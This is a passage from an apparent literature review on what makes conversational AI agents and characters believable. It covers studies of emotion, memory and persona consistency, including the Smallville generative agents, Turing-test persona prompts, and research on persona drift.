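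It is also unclear which kind of believability the correlation concerns. Clay and colleagues treat it as evidence about identity believability, but users who know that they are testing a chatbot can only say how convincing it is as a chatbot or a character. The result, as reported, is a reason to run a controlled experiment on identity believability, which is still needed.

Research on animated characters offers limited evidence that showing emotion makes an agent more believable. Work on FLAME, the emotion model behind the simulated dog PETEEI, suggested that emotion contributes to believability, but Bogdanovych and colleagues found only a small effect in a virtual world.

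### Is an agent without empathy threatening?

Clay and colleagues also write that users who anthropomorphise an agent but perceive no empathy in it may come to see it as a threat. They attribute this claim to Pelau, Dabija and Ene (2021), whose paper *What makes an AI device human-like?* examines how consumers respond to artificial intelligence in service industries.

Pelau and colleagues used questionnaires and statistically modeled how the answers were related. In the model, human-like psychological traits were associated with greater acceptance and trust, largely through perceptions of the device's empathy and the quality of the interaction. A device that seemed human-like but not empathetic would therefore gain little trust from its human-likeness.

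This is much milder than a threat, because people can distrust things that don't frighten them. Questionnaire answers also cannot show what would happen if a designer removed the empathy from a particular device. The study is about trust in devices that people know are artificial, so it did not measure character believability or identity believability.

Experiments suggest that emotion in a machine can itself be unsettling. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies*, found that people were more uneasy about a machine if they thought it could feel than if they thought it could plan and act. Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the Uncanny Valley of Mind*, showed 92 people the same virtual-reality scene, in which two digital characters had an emotional and empathetic conversation. Some participants believed that people controlled the characters, and others believed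 that a computer did. The scene seemed eeriest to those who thought the characters were artificial intelligences acting on their own.

Clay and colleagues could still be right about some agents. Gray and Wegner also found that people were uneasy about a human who could not feel. So people may be disturbed both when a human lacks feelings and when a machine seems to have them. If so, a lack of empathy would be most disturbing in an agent that the user takes for a human, and much less so in one the user knows is a program. This is a conjecture based on experiments that did not use ordinary chatbots.

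Much of the wider evidence concerns appearance. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies of trust and the uncanny valley, the supposed drop in people's liking for things that are almost but not quite human. Many found that the effect reduced trust, while others found no significant impact. Most of the studies relied on still images or hypothetical scenarios, which are a poor guide to how people feel during a conversation. In one experiment that Clay and colleagues mention, people reacted less negatively to a text chatbot than to an avatar that read the chatbot's text aloud.

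People's reports may also differ from their behavior. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants said they trusted an agent more when it looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended on how good the advice was. A user who calls an agent threatening on a questionnaire might likewise keep using it without much concern.

### Emotional language from large language models

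Large language models easily write warm, sympathetic sentences, so experimenters no longer have to build a special emotion system to study the effect of such language.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, examined 14 kinds of human-like behaviour, including empathy, validating the user's feelings and using the word "I". They then had 1,101 people talk to a model and found that these behaviours predicted how human-like it seemed. Because the study tested these behaviours together, it does not show how much of the effect was due to empathy.

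*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read descriptions of personal experiences and replies to them from an AI and from humans. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the humans were trained crisis responders and even when participants knew which replies the AI had written. But they were judging replies to somebody else, and a person in distress might react differently to the same words.

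Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied replies to people's own situations in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found AI-written replies more empathetic and supportive when told that a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the person or sharing their feelings, and much less from replies that emphasised understanding.

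This makes sense if people value an expression of sympathy as a sign that somebody cares. "That sounds exhausting, especially after the week you've had" can be accurate whoever writes it, but "I'm hurting with you" means less to a reader who thinks that nobody is hurting.

The same reader could still enjoy Orla. Her emotions concern porridge and the captain, so the visitor only has to go along with a story. A chatbot that says it cares about the user makes a claim about their real relationship, which is harder to treat as fiction. Bates's argument may apply better to agents with concerns of their own than to the sympathetic assistants in these experiments, though none of the experiments compared the two.

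In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's tone of voice rather than its words. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more engaging voice. The study examined loneliness and emotional dependence, not whether the more engaging voice made the chatbot more believable.

The table adds Kleinert and colleagues' experiment on closeness, in which the AI's advantage over humans depended on a label that called it human.

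| Experiment | Response measured | Did users know that it was an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Anthropomorphism | Yes |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Perceived compassion | In some of the experiments |
| Rubin and colleagues | Perceived empathy and support | Some did; others were told that it was a human |
| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness and emotional dependence | Yes |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness | Some did; others were told that it was a human |

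None of the five measured character or identity believability. Perceived empathy is closest to mind attribution, but a reader can call a reply empathetic because it is well written, without thinking its author feels anything.

The guessing games give only hints about identity believability. Asking about human experiences was a poor way for Jones and Bergen's interrogators to identify the human, so speaking well about feelings no longer gives a human witness much of an advantage. GPT-4.5 won with an introverted, reserved persona. Warmth might even count against a witness now that many people have used chatbots that sympathise with everything.

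A three-party game could test whether showing emotion makes an agent more believable by having the same model play two versions of the same persona. When asked about its day, one version would say it had failed its driving test. The other would say the same and add that it was still furious with the examiner.

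## Does an agent that learns and remembers seem more alive or more human?

An agent that was furious about its driving test on Monday should still remember the test on Tuesday. The Oz group expected believable characters to change over time. Based on experiments with a simulated dog, Clay and colleagues wrote that learning had the most impact on whether an agent seemed believable and intelligent.

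### How FLAME works

*FLAME* (Seif El-Nasr, Yen and Ioerger, 2000) describes a program, the Fuzzy Logic Adaptive Model of Emotions, that gives an agent emotions and lets experience change them. Like Reilly's Em, FLAME works out emotions from what events mean for the agent's goals. Em's expectations follow rules that its author wrote beforehand, but Seif El-Nasr and colleagues objected that real expectations change. For example, a student who has failed several computer science courses no longer expects to pass the next one.

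Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true, so a rule can apply to some degree between 0 and 1 instead of only applying or not. If a goal counts as "extremely important" to degree 0.7 and "slightly important" to degree 0.3, the rules for both apply. The program caps each rule's conclusion at the degree to which the rule applies, overlays the conclusions on a graph and takes the centre of the combined area as its answer. A small set of rules can then produce reactions that change smoothly with the situation.

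The simulated dog, PETEEI (a PET with Evolving Emotional Intelligence), runs on FLAME. Suppose its owner takes away the food dish while it is hungry:

1. The program rates the event's impact on the goal of avoiding starvation as highly negative, and the goal as extremely important. A rule therefore makes the event highly undesirable.
2. An undesirable event produces distress. The owner's action also violates the dog's standards, which produces reproach, and distress and reproach together make anger.
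3. The program looks for competing states. Strong hunger or pain can override an emotion. If a positive and a negative emotion are about equally strong, the dog's recent mood decides between them.
4. A rule connects high anger and the missing dish to a behaviour, and the dog barks at its owner.
5. The anger fades over the next few cycles. Negative emotions fade more slowly than positive ones.

If the owner also hits the dog every time the dish is taken away, the dog will feel fear as well as anger, so a different rule applies and it only growls.

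The learning component supplies four kinds of knowledge:

- *Associations* connect objects with feelings. If a needle causes pain of 30% the first time, the dog expects 30% the next time and is afraid as soon as the needle appears. After 99 harmless encounters the expected pain falls to 0.3%. The program takes a plain average, so ten harmless needles in a row reassure the dog no more than ten scattered ones.
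- *Consequences* connect events with the rewards or harm that eventually follow, even several steps later. Mood affects these estimates. In one worked example the dog does slightly better to ignore a ball than to play with it, but a good mood gives extra weight to pleasant outcomes and reverses the choice.
- *The owner's habits* come from counting sequences of three actions. If the owner has often gone to the kitchen, opened the cupboard and then fed the dog, the first two actions lead it to expect food.
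- *Good and bad actions* come from the owner's feedback. If a yell counts as −2 and a blow as −6, barking that has earned one of each has an average value of −4, and the dog will feel ashamed of it.

### Twenty-one students and four dogs

Seif El-Nasr and colleagues tested PETEEI on 21 undergraduates at Texas A&M University. They deliberately chose mostly first-year students, because a biologist might have compared the program with a real animal and an interface designer might have judged its buttons. Each student used four versions of the dog, in an order that varied between students, and followed instruction sheets for interacting with it.

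One version of the dog had random emotions and behaviour. Another followed rules with sharp boundaries and fixed expectations. A third replaced the sharp boundaries with fuzzy logic, and the full version added learning. The dog didn't move in any version. Students heard barks and growls, read a description of what the dog was doing, and saw a display of its internal emotions.

| Version | How convincing the behaviour was | Overall intelligence | How much the dog learned about the user |
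|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Rules | 4.33 | 3.19 | 0.5 |
| Fuzzy logic | 5.43 | 3.05 | 0.9 |
| Fuzzy logic with learning | 8.1 | 7.05 | 7.7 |

Seif El-Nasr, Ioerger and Yen (1999) had already concluded in *PETEEI* that learning makes an agent significantly more believable, and these ratings support that. The 2000 paper goes further, calling learning "most important for creating the appearance of intelligence and believability".

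This is true of the intelligence ratings, which rose 4 points when learning was added but only 2 when rules replaced random behaviour. But the questionnaire had just defined intelligence partly as the ability to adapt, so a dog that adapts was bound to score well.

Ratings for convincing behaviour rose more when rules replaced random behaviour (3.3 points) than when learning was added (2.7 points), so reacting sensibly at all seems to have mattered more than learning. Arguably, the useful comparison is between ways of improving a dog that already works, since nobody would release one that behaves at random. Learning then comes out ahead of fuzzy logic, which added 1.1 points, but this is a much narrower claim because it ranks only two improvements.

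The students also had unusual help in noticing what the dog had learned. Seif El-Nasr and colleagues displayed its emotions because they wanted to test the emotion model as well as the dog's actions, so students could watch the fear level jump when a needle appeared. Few chatbots have such a display. One student preferred PETEEI to Petz, a commercial virtual pet, because it "shows me more about how the pet learns". The students rated how convincing the dog was only after answering several questions about whether it learned, so they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

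Every version that learned also had emotions, and much of what PETEEI learns affects them. The experiment therefore shows that emotions are more convincing when experience can change them. It didn't test whether learning would help an agent that shows no emotion. Bogdanovych and colleagues provide some further support, since they also found a benefit from behaviour that changes over time. But nobody asked the students whether the dog was human, so the ratings are evidence only about character believability.

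Players can also train game characters themselves. *Oui, Chef!!* (Cimolino, Lee and colleagues, 2019) does this with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples. Clay and colleagues quote Cimolino and colleagues as calling the results "easily recognizable, and sometimes delightfully surprising". Players who recognise their own lessons in a character's behaviour have good reason to find it lively, but they are also constantly reminded that they are training a program.

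### Memory in Smallville

PETEEI's long-term memory consisted of averages and counts, so it could learn to fear needles but could not describe its first encounter with one. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) gave simulated characters memories of specific events, written in plain English. The 25 characters lived in Smallville, a village like the one in *The Sims*, and ran on GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT.

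Whatever a character observes goes into a time-stamped list, the memory stream. The list was too long for the model to read whole, so the program selected records by adding up three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- *Recency* falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the record. After a week, it has dropped to about 43% of its starting value.
- *Importance* is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when it stores the record. Tidying a room got 2, and asking someone out on a date got 8.
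- *Relevance* measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation.

Reflection turns records into general conclusions. Two or three times a day, once enough important things had happened, the model read the latest 100 records, generated questions they might answer, retrieved more records for each question and drew conclusions from them. The conclusions then joined the memory stream. This helped when Klaus, a student, was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflection, he picked the neighbour he ran into most often, although they only ever met in passing. With reflection, he picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

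Planning keeps a character's day coherent. The model outlined the day in five to eight parts, then divided these into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The character could change the plan if something came up. Without a plan, Klaus would have lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one, although each lunch would be believable by itself.

Park and colleagues tested what these parts contributed by removing them from the system. After two simulated days, they interviewed the characters with questions such as "Who is running for mayor?" and "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" The full system and three reduced versions answered. One crowdworker per character also watched a replay of the character's life and wrote answers in its voice. Then 100 people recruited through Prolific each watched a replay, with access to the character's memories, and ranked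 the five sets of answers from most to least believable.

Park and colleagues converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, a system that Xbox uses to rank players.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

With TrueSkill's usual settings, these ratings imply that the full system would outrank the version with no memory about 93% of the time and the version without reflection about 69% of the time. The paper describes the gap between the best and worst versions as eight standard deviations, but these measure uncertainty about the ratings, not how much the evaluators disagreed, so the figure can make the gap seem larger than it is.

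The largest drop, 4.4 points, came from removing the characters' observations. Some of this drop was inevitable, since a character with no record of the election cannot say who is running. The evaluators could look up the right answer, so the rankings partly measure accuracy. Park and colleagues removed the parts in a fixed order, so the experiment doesn't show what planning would have added to a system that could already reflect.

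The experiment is good evidence that memory helps make characters believable, at least when the questions call for memory. It does not show that the characters were more believable than people. Park and colleagues used the crowdworkers as a check on basic competence, not as the best that humans could do, and had to replace four of the 25 sets of answers because they were incoherent or out of character. The evaluators were judging villagers in a simulation and were not asked whether a human had written the answers.

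Memory also caused problems in Smallville. Tom knew he was supposed to discuss the election at Isabella's Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure there was a party, because the program had retrieved one record and missed another. As characters discovered more places, some began going to the bar for lunch. Isabella rarely turned down other characters' suggestions, and eventually said she was very interested in English literature, which had not been one of her interests. The Oz group had asked for change that fits a character's personality, but Isabella's change seems to have replaced some of her personality.

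### What has followed

The Smallville experiment used a model far weaker than today's, and simulating two days took several days and cost thousands of dollars. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) describes some of its successors. MemGPT moves information between the text a model is currently processing and a larger store. MemoryBank, built for AI companions, adjusts what it keeps according to each memory's age and importance. Newer benchmarks such as LongMemEval test whether a system can update its stored information and recognise when it doesn't have the answer.

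Most studies of agent memory test whether the system retrieved the right fact. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, complain that few researchers have measured how memory affects users. They adapted Smallville's memory scoring for Kim, a humanoid robot head, and gave extra weight to emotional memories.

Forty-three people, mostly students, told the researchers their names and a few preferences, such as a comfort food and a hobby. A week later, each watched two videos of Kim responding to the same six prompts, one with memory of those details and one without. Kim suggested ordering pizza in the video without memory, but with memory it might suggest ramen and add that the viewer had called ramen a favourite comfort meal.

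Memory raised Kim's sociability from 3.77 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, chiefly because viewers found Kim warmer and more trustworthy. Ratings of how alive, natural, real and humanlike Kim seemed rose only from 2.78 to 3.02, which could easily be chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and watching a video is a poor substitute for being remembered in conversation. The researchers had also entered the preferences by hand, so viewers were reacting to personal details rather than to a robot that had learned.

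Memory had a better result in another video study, *M2HRI* (2026), in which 15 people watched recordings of somebody talking to two small humanoid robots, with and without long-term memory. Memory raised ratings of how natural the interaction was by about one point, and ratings of the robots' awareness of the user's preferences by more than two and a half. But noticing that awareness is nearly the same as noticing that the memory was switched on, and a conversation can be natural without making a robot seem human.

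### Chatbots that remember their users

In *Tailored to you*, a much larger Google DeepMind experiment, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot started afresh each day, another had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a survey the user had filled in. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated contact than on whether it knew anything about them. Researchers who followed only users of the chatbot with memory would probably have attributed the effects of repeated contact to memory.

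Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues that is more relevant to whether an agent seems alive. Giving a chatbot access to earlier chats made people more inclined to see it as a friend rather than a tool and to think of AI as conscious, though it did not make the chatbot more appealing. The changes in how people saw the chatbot and AI are signs of mind attribution rather than identity believability.

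An agent can also store information without making users feel remembered. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested two versions of a stress-management chatbot in the field. Both received summaries of earlier conversations, but only one kept a memory of measurements from the user's wearable device. Of that version's users, 41% praised its memory or its use of their data, yet about a quarter complained that it forgot earlier conversations, a share similar to that for the other version.

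People who use companion apps connect memory with seeming human. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), one interviewee thought a companion AI "feels more like a person", while ChatGPT was a "very intelligent box", a difference the paper relates to the companions' ongoing memory. However, companion apps also come with names, personalities and a chatty tone, any of which could have the same effect. One person interviewed by Guo and colleagues mentioned memory specifically. When the character remembered something on its own, the interviewee felt more immersed, and "It feels like he is a real person." This interviewee uses the app for role-play and knows the character is artificial, so the quote describes a feeling rather than a belief that the character is human.

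### Remembering too much

Users in the same interviews also had many complaints about how companions used their memory. One user was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked, "are you okay?", because the user had been feeling low two days earlier. Another companion interrupted a life-or-death conflict in a role-play to comfort the user about a fear of thunder it had remembered. A user who wanted an iced drink to cool down got a reminder to avoid cold things. One character owned a green agate watch, and the AI mentioned it so often that the charming detail became annoying.

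In most of these cases the AI had the facts right, but the user complained that it couldn't tell "which memories fit which moment". This resembles Ortony's point about emotions that don't suit the situation. A friend who asks about your bad week in the middle of a song seems not to be paying attention to you, and forgetting the bad week might have done less damage.

The interviewees preferred characters that showed memory by continuing a shared activity. One liked being asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet. Another described a character silently putting the user's hand in his pocket, as he had done before. Neither character said it remembered. These are the views of eight people, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

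Benchmarks suggest that agents often overuse what they remember about users. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents bring personal information into replies where it doesn't belong. Agents with memory scored between 26% and 61% lower than the same agents without memory. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests for similar faults, such as repeatedly basing recommendations on the same preference or mentioning private information in the wrong setting. Both benchmarks grade the agents' behaviour, so neither can show how much less human these faults make an agent seem to users.

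Kim's viewers found the robot about equally disturbing whether it remembered them (4.23 on the seven-point scale) or not (4.22). But the robot only brought up things like comfort food, which few people mind hearing about.

Guo and colleagues wrote instructions for a model to check whether a memory is still true, whether the user would allow its use, and whether this is the right time to use it. Two language models acting as judges preferred the resulting replies overall, though no users have yet compared them. The instructions could also make a model too cautious. In one test, a user was losing sleep over "that thing", and the background information included a delayed project and a lease renewal. A friend would have guessed which one the user meant, but the model mentioned neither and asked.

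None of these studies measured identity believability. Kim's viewers could see that the agent was a robot, and users of companion apps know they are talking to software. The imitation games don't fill this gap, because their conversations lasted only 5 or 15 minutes, too short to test long-term memory. Over several weeks, memory might make an agent either more or less likely to be judged human. An agent posing as a colleague would arouse suspicion if it forgot an argument from a few days earlier, but it might also do so if it quoted that argument word for word months later. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were often right when they judged witnesses by what the witnesses didn't know, and judging them by what they have forgotten may well work too.

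## Does a consistent persona make an agent believable?

A persona is the stable identity an agent presents, including its biography, traits and manner of speaking. Memory helps an agent keep its story consistent, but that story is only part of its persona. Animators, novelists and most of the researchers discussed so far assume that a believable character has to be consistent, though they don't all mean the same thing by "consistent".

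### Facts, traits and manner

Orla, the ship's cook, could be inconsistent in at least three ways:

- *Factual consistency* means not contradicting what the agent has already said. Orla fails if she has cooked for the captain for eleven years at noon and joined the ship last spring by one o'clock.
- *Trait consistency* means that the character stays recognisable. Orla fails if, after eleven years of resenting the captain, she sweetly forgives a visitor who calls her bread inedible.
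- *Expressive consistency* means that how the agent talks or moves fits what it says. Orla fails if she declares herself furious in the tone of a hotel welcome message.

An agent can succeed at one of these and fail at another, as Valerie did, one of the robot receptionists in *Believable robot characters*. Drama students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University wrote her a life story, and the engineers stored it in a database with dates attached to every fact, which is a good way to prevent contradictions. If a visitor asked who her boyfriend was, the program looked up the current one, and it could also look up who he had been the previous January.

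Valerie's writers meant her to be naive, slightly neurotic and very pleasant. But she failed to understand about a quarter of what visitors typed, and one of her stock replies began "Look, I can give you directions" and ended by saying that she couldn't help with anything else. Visitors heard this reply so often that it dominated their impression of her, and they found her snide or even hostile. Although the facts about her were consistent, her personality didn't come across as her writers had planned. For the next robot, Tank, the team rewrote all such stock replies to suit the character.

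### Personality by numbers

Clay and colleagues cite Cybercafe, the Stanford system by Daniel Rousseau and Barbara Hayes-Roth, to support the claim that people find consistent characters believable. The best available description of the system is a short second-hand summary, *Personalities for Cyberspace*, which the computer scientist Clark Elliott wrote in 1997.

Users met the characters in an online chat room and built a story with them. An author specified each character's personality by setting traits such as self-confidence, activity and friendliness on numerical scales. Each character also had changeable states, which covered its own mood (happy or sad), its feelings about what another character had done (grateful or angry), and whom it liked or hated. Traits and states together determined how the character reacted.

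With these settings an author could make a character that was nasty, shy, lazy or "selective", meaning friendly with some people and nasty with others. The selective character shows that behaviour can vary a great deal while personality stays the same. Somebody who saw it greet one customer warmly and insult the next might call it inconsistent until they noticed that it always insulted the same customer.

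According to Elliott, early exploratory studies found that users recognised the intended personalities and responded to them in socially coherent ways. He doesn't report the number of participants or any ratings of believability. Recognising a personality is also easier than believing in it. For example, a waiter who sighs before every sentence is clearly lazy, but he soon seems like a caricature. Elliott's account therefore supports the claim that numerical traits can produce distinct characters, but Clay and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the research.

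In 2000, Katherine Isbister and Clifford Nass tested expressive consistency more directly, with 40 participants. They varied whether a computer character's words and posture each suggested an extravert or an introvert, so the two sometimes matched and sometimes conflicted. Participants preferred the characters whose words and posture matched.

This is the clearest evidence that a mismatch bothers people, but the result concerns preference rather than believability. People can dislike a character they find believable, and a real person may say confident things while staring at the floor. A sample of 40 can also reveal only fairly large differences. In a later experiment in a virtual world, Bogdanovych and colleagues found no significant benefit from either personality or consistency.

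### Keeping to a profile

Text-only chatbots have no posture, and most work on their consistency has concerned facts. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) describes a competition for chatbots that make small talk. The organisers wanted a standard task because researchers had no agreed way to compare such chatbots.

Each bot received a profile of a few short sentences and talked with people about subjects such as hobbies, work, family and pets. In a sample record on Hugging Face, a site for sharing research data and models, the bot's profile includes being in high school, getting straight As and wanting to become a physical therapist.

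The people who talked to the bots could score the conversation from 1 to 5 by how much they liked it. They could also look at two profiles, the bot's own and one picked at random, and choose the one they thought their partner had been using. The data list the two judgments separately, so a bot can do well on one and badly on the other.

The sample record shows how that could happen. The bot asks how the person's day is, and the person answers, "Hi! Great!" The bot replies, "I am good thanks for asking are you currently in high school?", although the person hadn't asked how it was. The question about high school is also abrupt, but its source is obvious to anyone who has read the bot's profile. Someone choosing between this profile and one about, say, a retired fisherman would probably choose correctly, but might not want to continue the conversation.

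The choice between profiles measures whether a bot reveals its profile, which isn't quite the same as factual consistency either. The easiest way to reveal a profile is to talk about oneself too much, and a bot that recited its whole profile in the first message would be identified every time. If a bot never mentioned its profile, it would never contradict it, but people would have to guess and would be right half the time.

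This is evidence that keeping to a profile is not enough for good conversation, but it leaves open whether a profile helps. People did rate chatbots trained on profile-based conversations as more engaging than chatbots trained on film subtitles or Twitter posts, but those texts differ in many other ways, so the profiles may not be the reason. The scores also depended on who gave them, since paid workers had better conversations with the bots than volunteers did and scored the bots higher. None of these ratings measured whether people thought their partner was human.

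### What a persona prompt changes

The strongest evidence that a persona affects identity believability is that GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when its instructions included one. Jones and Bergen (2025) printed those instructions in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier version of their paper. The instructions describe a 19-year-old, but most of them have little to do with who that person is.

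| Aspect | What the persona prompt asked for | How it could help, apart from consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture and video games | Resembles somebody an interrogator expects to meet online |
| Style | No full stop at the end of a sentence, no apostrophes in shortened words, some slang | Differs from the polished prose people associate with AI |
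| Length | Usually fewer than five words | Gives the interrogator less to examine |
| Knowledge | No broad knowledge of the world, and no pretending to have it | Interrogators take ignorance as a human sign |
| Effort | Not trying very hard to seem human | Avoids sounding eager to please |

Jones and Bergen gave their language models, with or without the persona, a name, a city, a set of languages and the local time at the start of each game. Both versions of GPT-4.5 therefore had some biographical facts to stay consistent with, and the persona mainly added a particular manner.

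Shorter messages also arrived sooner, because the software imitated typing by delaying each message by about 0.3 seconds per character, plus a little for reading and thinking. A 20-character reply would take less than ten seconds and a 200-character one more than a minute, in a game that lasted at most five minutes. An interrogator who noticed only that one witness was quick and casual and the other slow and wordy would have been responding to the persona prompt's effect on style and speed, rather than to either witness's identity.

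Consistency probably explains little of the gain. A typical witness sent about four replies of five words each, which left little room for self-contradiction, and an interrogator would have had to ask about the same thing twice to catch a contradiction. A consistent style may have mattered more, since one carefully punctuated paragraph among the slang would look odd.

Jones and Bergen consider whether the persona worked through "cheap tricks" of grammar and vocabulary. They accept that style is part of the explanation and that models might fail for superficial reasons, but argue that such tricks alone could not make a model succeed, because it had to seem more human than the real person it was competing with. However, a trick can win that comparison if it matches interrogators' mistaken ideas about how people type.

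An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same biography in every game and switching four features on or off independently: casual style, short replies, permission not to know things, and consistency. In the inconsistent versions, the software would change one biographical fact and one writing habit halfway through the game. Every reply would come after the same delay, so that short messages did not arrive faster.

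This makes 16 versions, but every game would count towards all four comparisons because each feature is on in half of the games. About 800 games would usually be enough to detect a feature that changes the win rate from 50% to 60%. The games should last at least 15 minutes, and interrogators should have to return to an earlier topic before deciding. Otherwise they might never notice the inconsistency, and a null result would be uninformative.

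### Imitating one particular person

Jones and Bergen's model could pose as any plausible 19-year-old, but the impersonator in Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game must be consistent with someone the interrogator already knows.

Three people who know one another play a game by text. One is the target, who chats naturally, and another pretends to be the target. The third, the interrogator, has ten minutes to work out which is which. The players have to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator can't identify the target simply by asking something like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?"

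Ten groups of three first played without any AI. Interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing. In the group whose members knew each other best, the interrogators were wrong every time, but in the next two closest groups they were always right. This may be because close friends are better at both imitating each other and spotting an imitation.

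Wellyanto and colleagues then built a system to impersonate the lead author. It had 434,085 messages from his conversations over about a decade, the results of a 120-question personality test, his notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software retrieved the 50 passages from the old messages closest in meaning to the current chat. It sent them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with the test results, style notes and autobiography, then displayed the answer at a human typing speed.

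The judges were 20 of the author's friends, all men, who had known him for between 2 and 13 years. They were not told beforehand that an AI would take part. The judges chose the system over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, but they chose the author over the system in 13 of 20.

Neither result differs significantly from chance. Interrogators would have had to choose the author in at least 15 of the 20 rounds to show that they could tell him from the system. Given these results, the system could plausibly be chosen over him anywhere from 18% to 57% of the time, so it may be nearly indistinguishable from him or fairly easy to spot. The author was also at a disadvantage because he was answering two chats at once. The test involved only one man, with his friends as interrogators, and one system, built on a model that has since been withdrawn.

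Interviews afterwards showed that the system had the author's habits but overused them. One friend noticed "the overuse of emojis", and another saw "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. A third said the author usually writes "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, but the system wrote it early on. An impersonator that repeats a person's habits at every opportunity hasn't learned when the person uses them.

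The system also made mistakes about how the author would behave. When one friend called him incompetent, the system did not push back, which the friend found suspicious because the real author would have. The system also tended to answer everything at once in what someone called "a big wrap-up paragraph". The author mentioned New Orleans, which helped one friend identify him because they had been there together for a bachelor party. The system was given the same conversation but did not mention the city.

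Some of these faults may come from the instruction to stay on topic, which could have discouraged the model from arguing. But the model also repeated itself, even though the instructions ruled out repeated messages.

Being taken for a particular man is a stricter standard than being taken for a human, and an agent can meet the second without meeting the first. For example, a friend might decide that a message doesn't sound like its supposed author and conclude that another friend wrote it. When asked whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 participants reported no suspicion. This suggests fairly high identity believability, though the question was asked only after the games and covered all of them together.

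### Do models stay in character?

Ten minutes is short compared with the months some people spend talking to a companion app. As a conversation goes on, an agent can gradually lose its assigned persona, which is called persona drift. One proposed explanation is that the instructions describing the persona make up a shrinking share of the text the model is processing, so they influence the next reply less.

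Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. In some conversations the models had to answer questions about the character, such as what its favourite book was, and in others they had to respond in character to ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe.

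The characters' knowledge, style and habit of staying in role all declined, more so when the model had tasks to do. Answers to a personality questionnaire also became less like the character's and more like those of the same model with no persona. The models seem to have gone back to behaving like assistants. The length of the conversations doesn't explain this as a processing limit, since even the longest were well within the amount of text the models could process.

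Newer models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. They compared several ways of keeping the students in character across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and none eliminated drift. Repeating the full persona description reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. The best method reduced it by 87%, using another model to identify which behaviours had faded and write an instruction about them. However, this method had an advantage because it targeted the same list of symptoms that the judges used for scoring.

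Leins and colleagues also cite research in which models still described their persona correctly when asked directly, even as it faded from their behaviour in free conversation. Their factual consistency outlasted their trait consistency, so a developer who checks a character by asking "Who are you?" could miss the problem.

Agents do not always drift from their personas. *ANIMASK* (2026) reports that characters with explicit personas kept their knowledge, relationships and traits throughout simulated stories. Their average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and scores did not typically decline under any of six models. Stories may make consistency easier, because every scene gives the character a reason to act like itself. The subject of a conversation also affects how closely models keep to their default assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models stayed close to it when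 coding or helping with writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI.

Little is known about whether users notice any of this. Language models did the scoring in the experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues and by Leins and colleagues, and a model that rates every passage against a list of traits may detect changes that a person chatting would miss. The conversations in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment were also longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats, so most users would see only the start of the decline.

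The nearest evidence from users comes from *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), in which people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders. Most noticed the changes, and one said that raising a trait called "decency" turned the chatbot from "borderline rude" to "respectful". But 15 people, a quarter of the participants, reported that the sliders had little effect. Some of the sliders may have done very little, but if these participants missed changes they had just made themselves, people could easily miss a gradual change.

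Users might not always mind when an agent's persona drifts. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined drift in long programming sessions, after which a model that would normally deny having preferences might say that it prefers Python. For its developers this is a loss of consistency, but a user could find that having a favourite programming language makes the assistant more of a character. People also differ in how consistent they are. *REALTALK* (2025) collected 21 days of messages between real people and found that some participants kept much the same emotional manner with different partners, while others changed it considerably.

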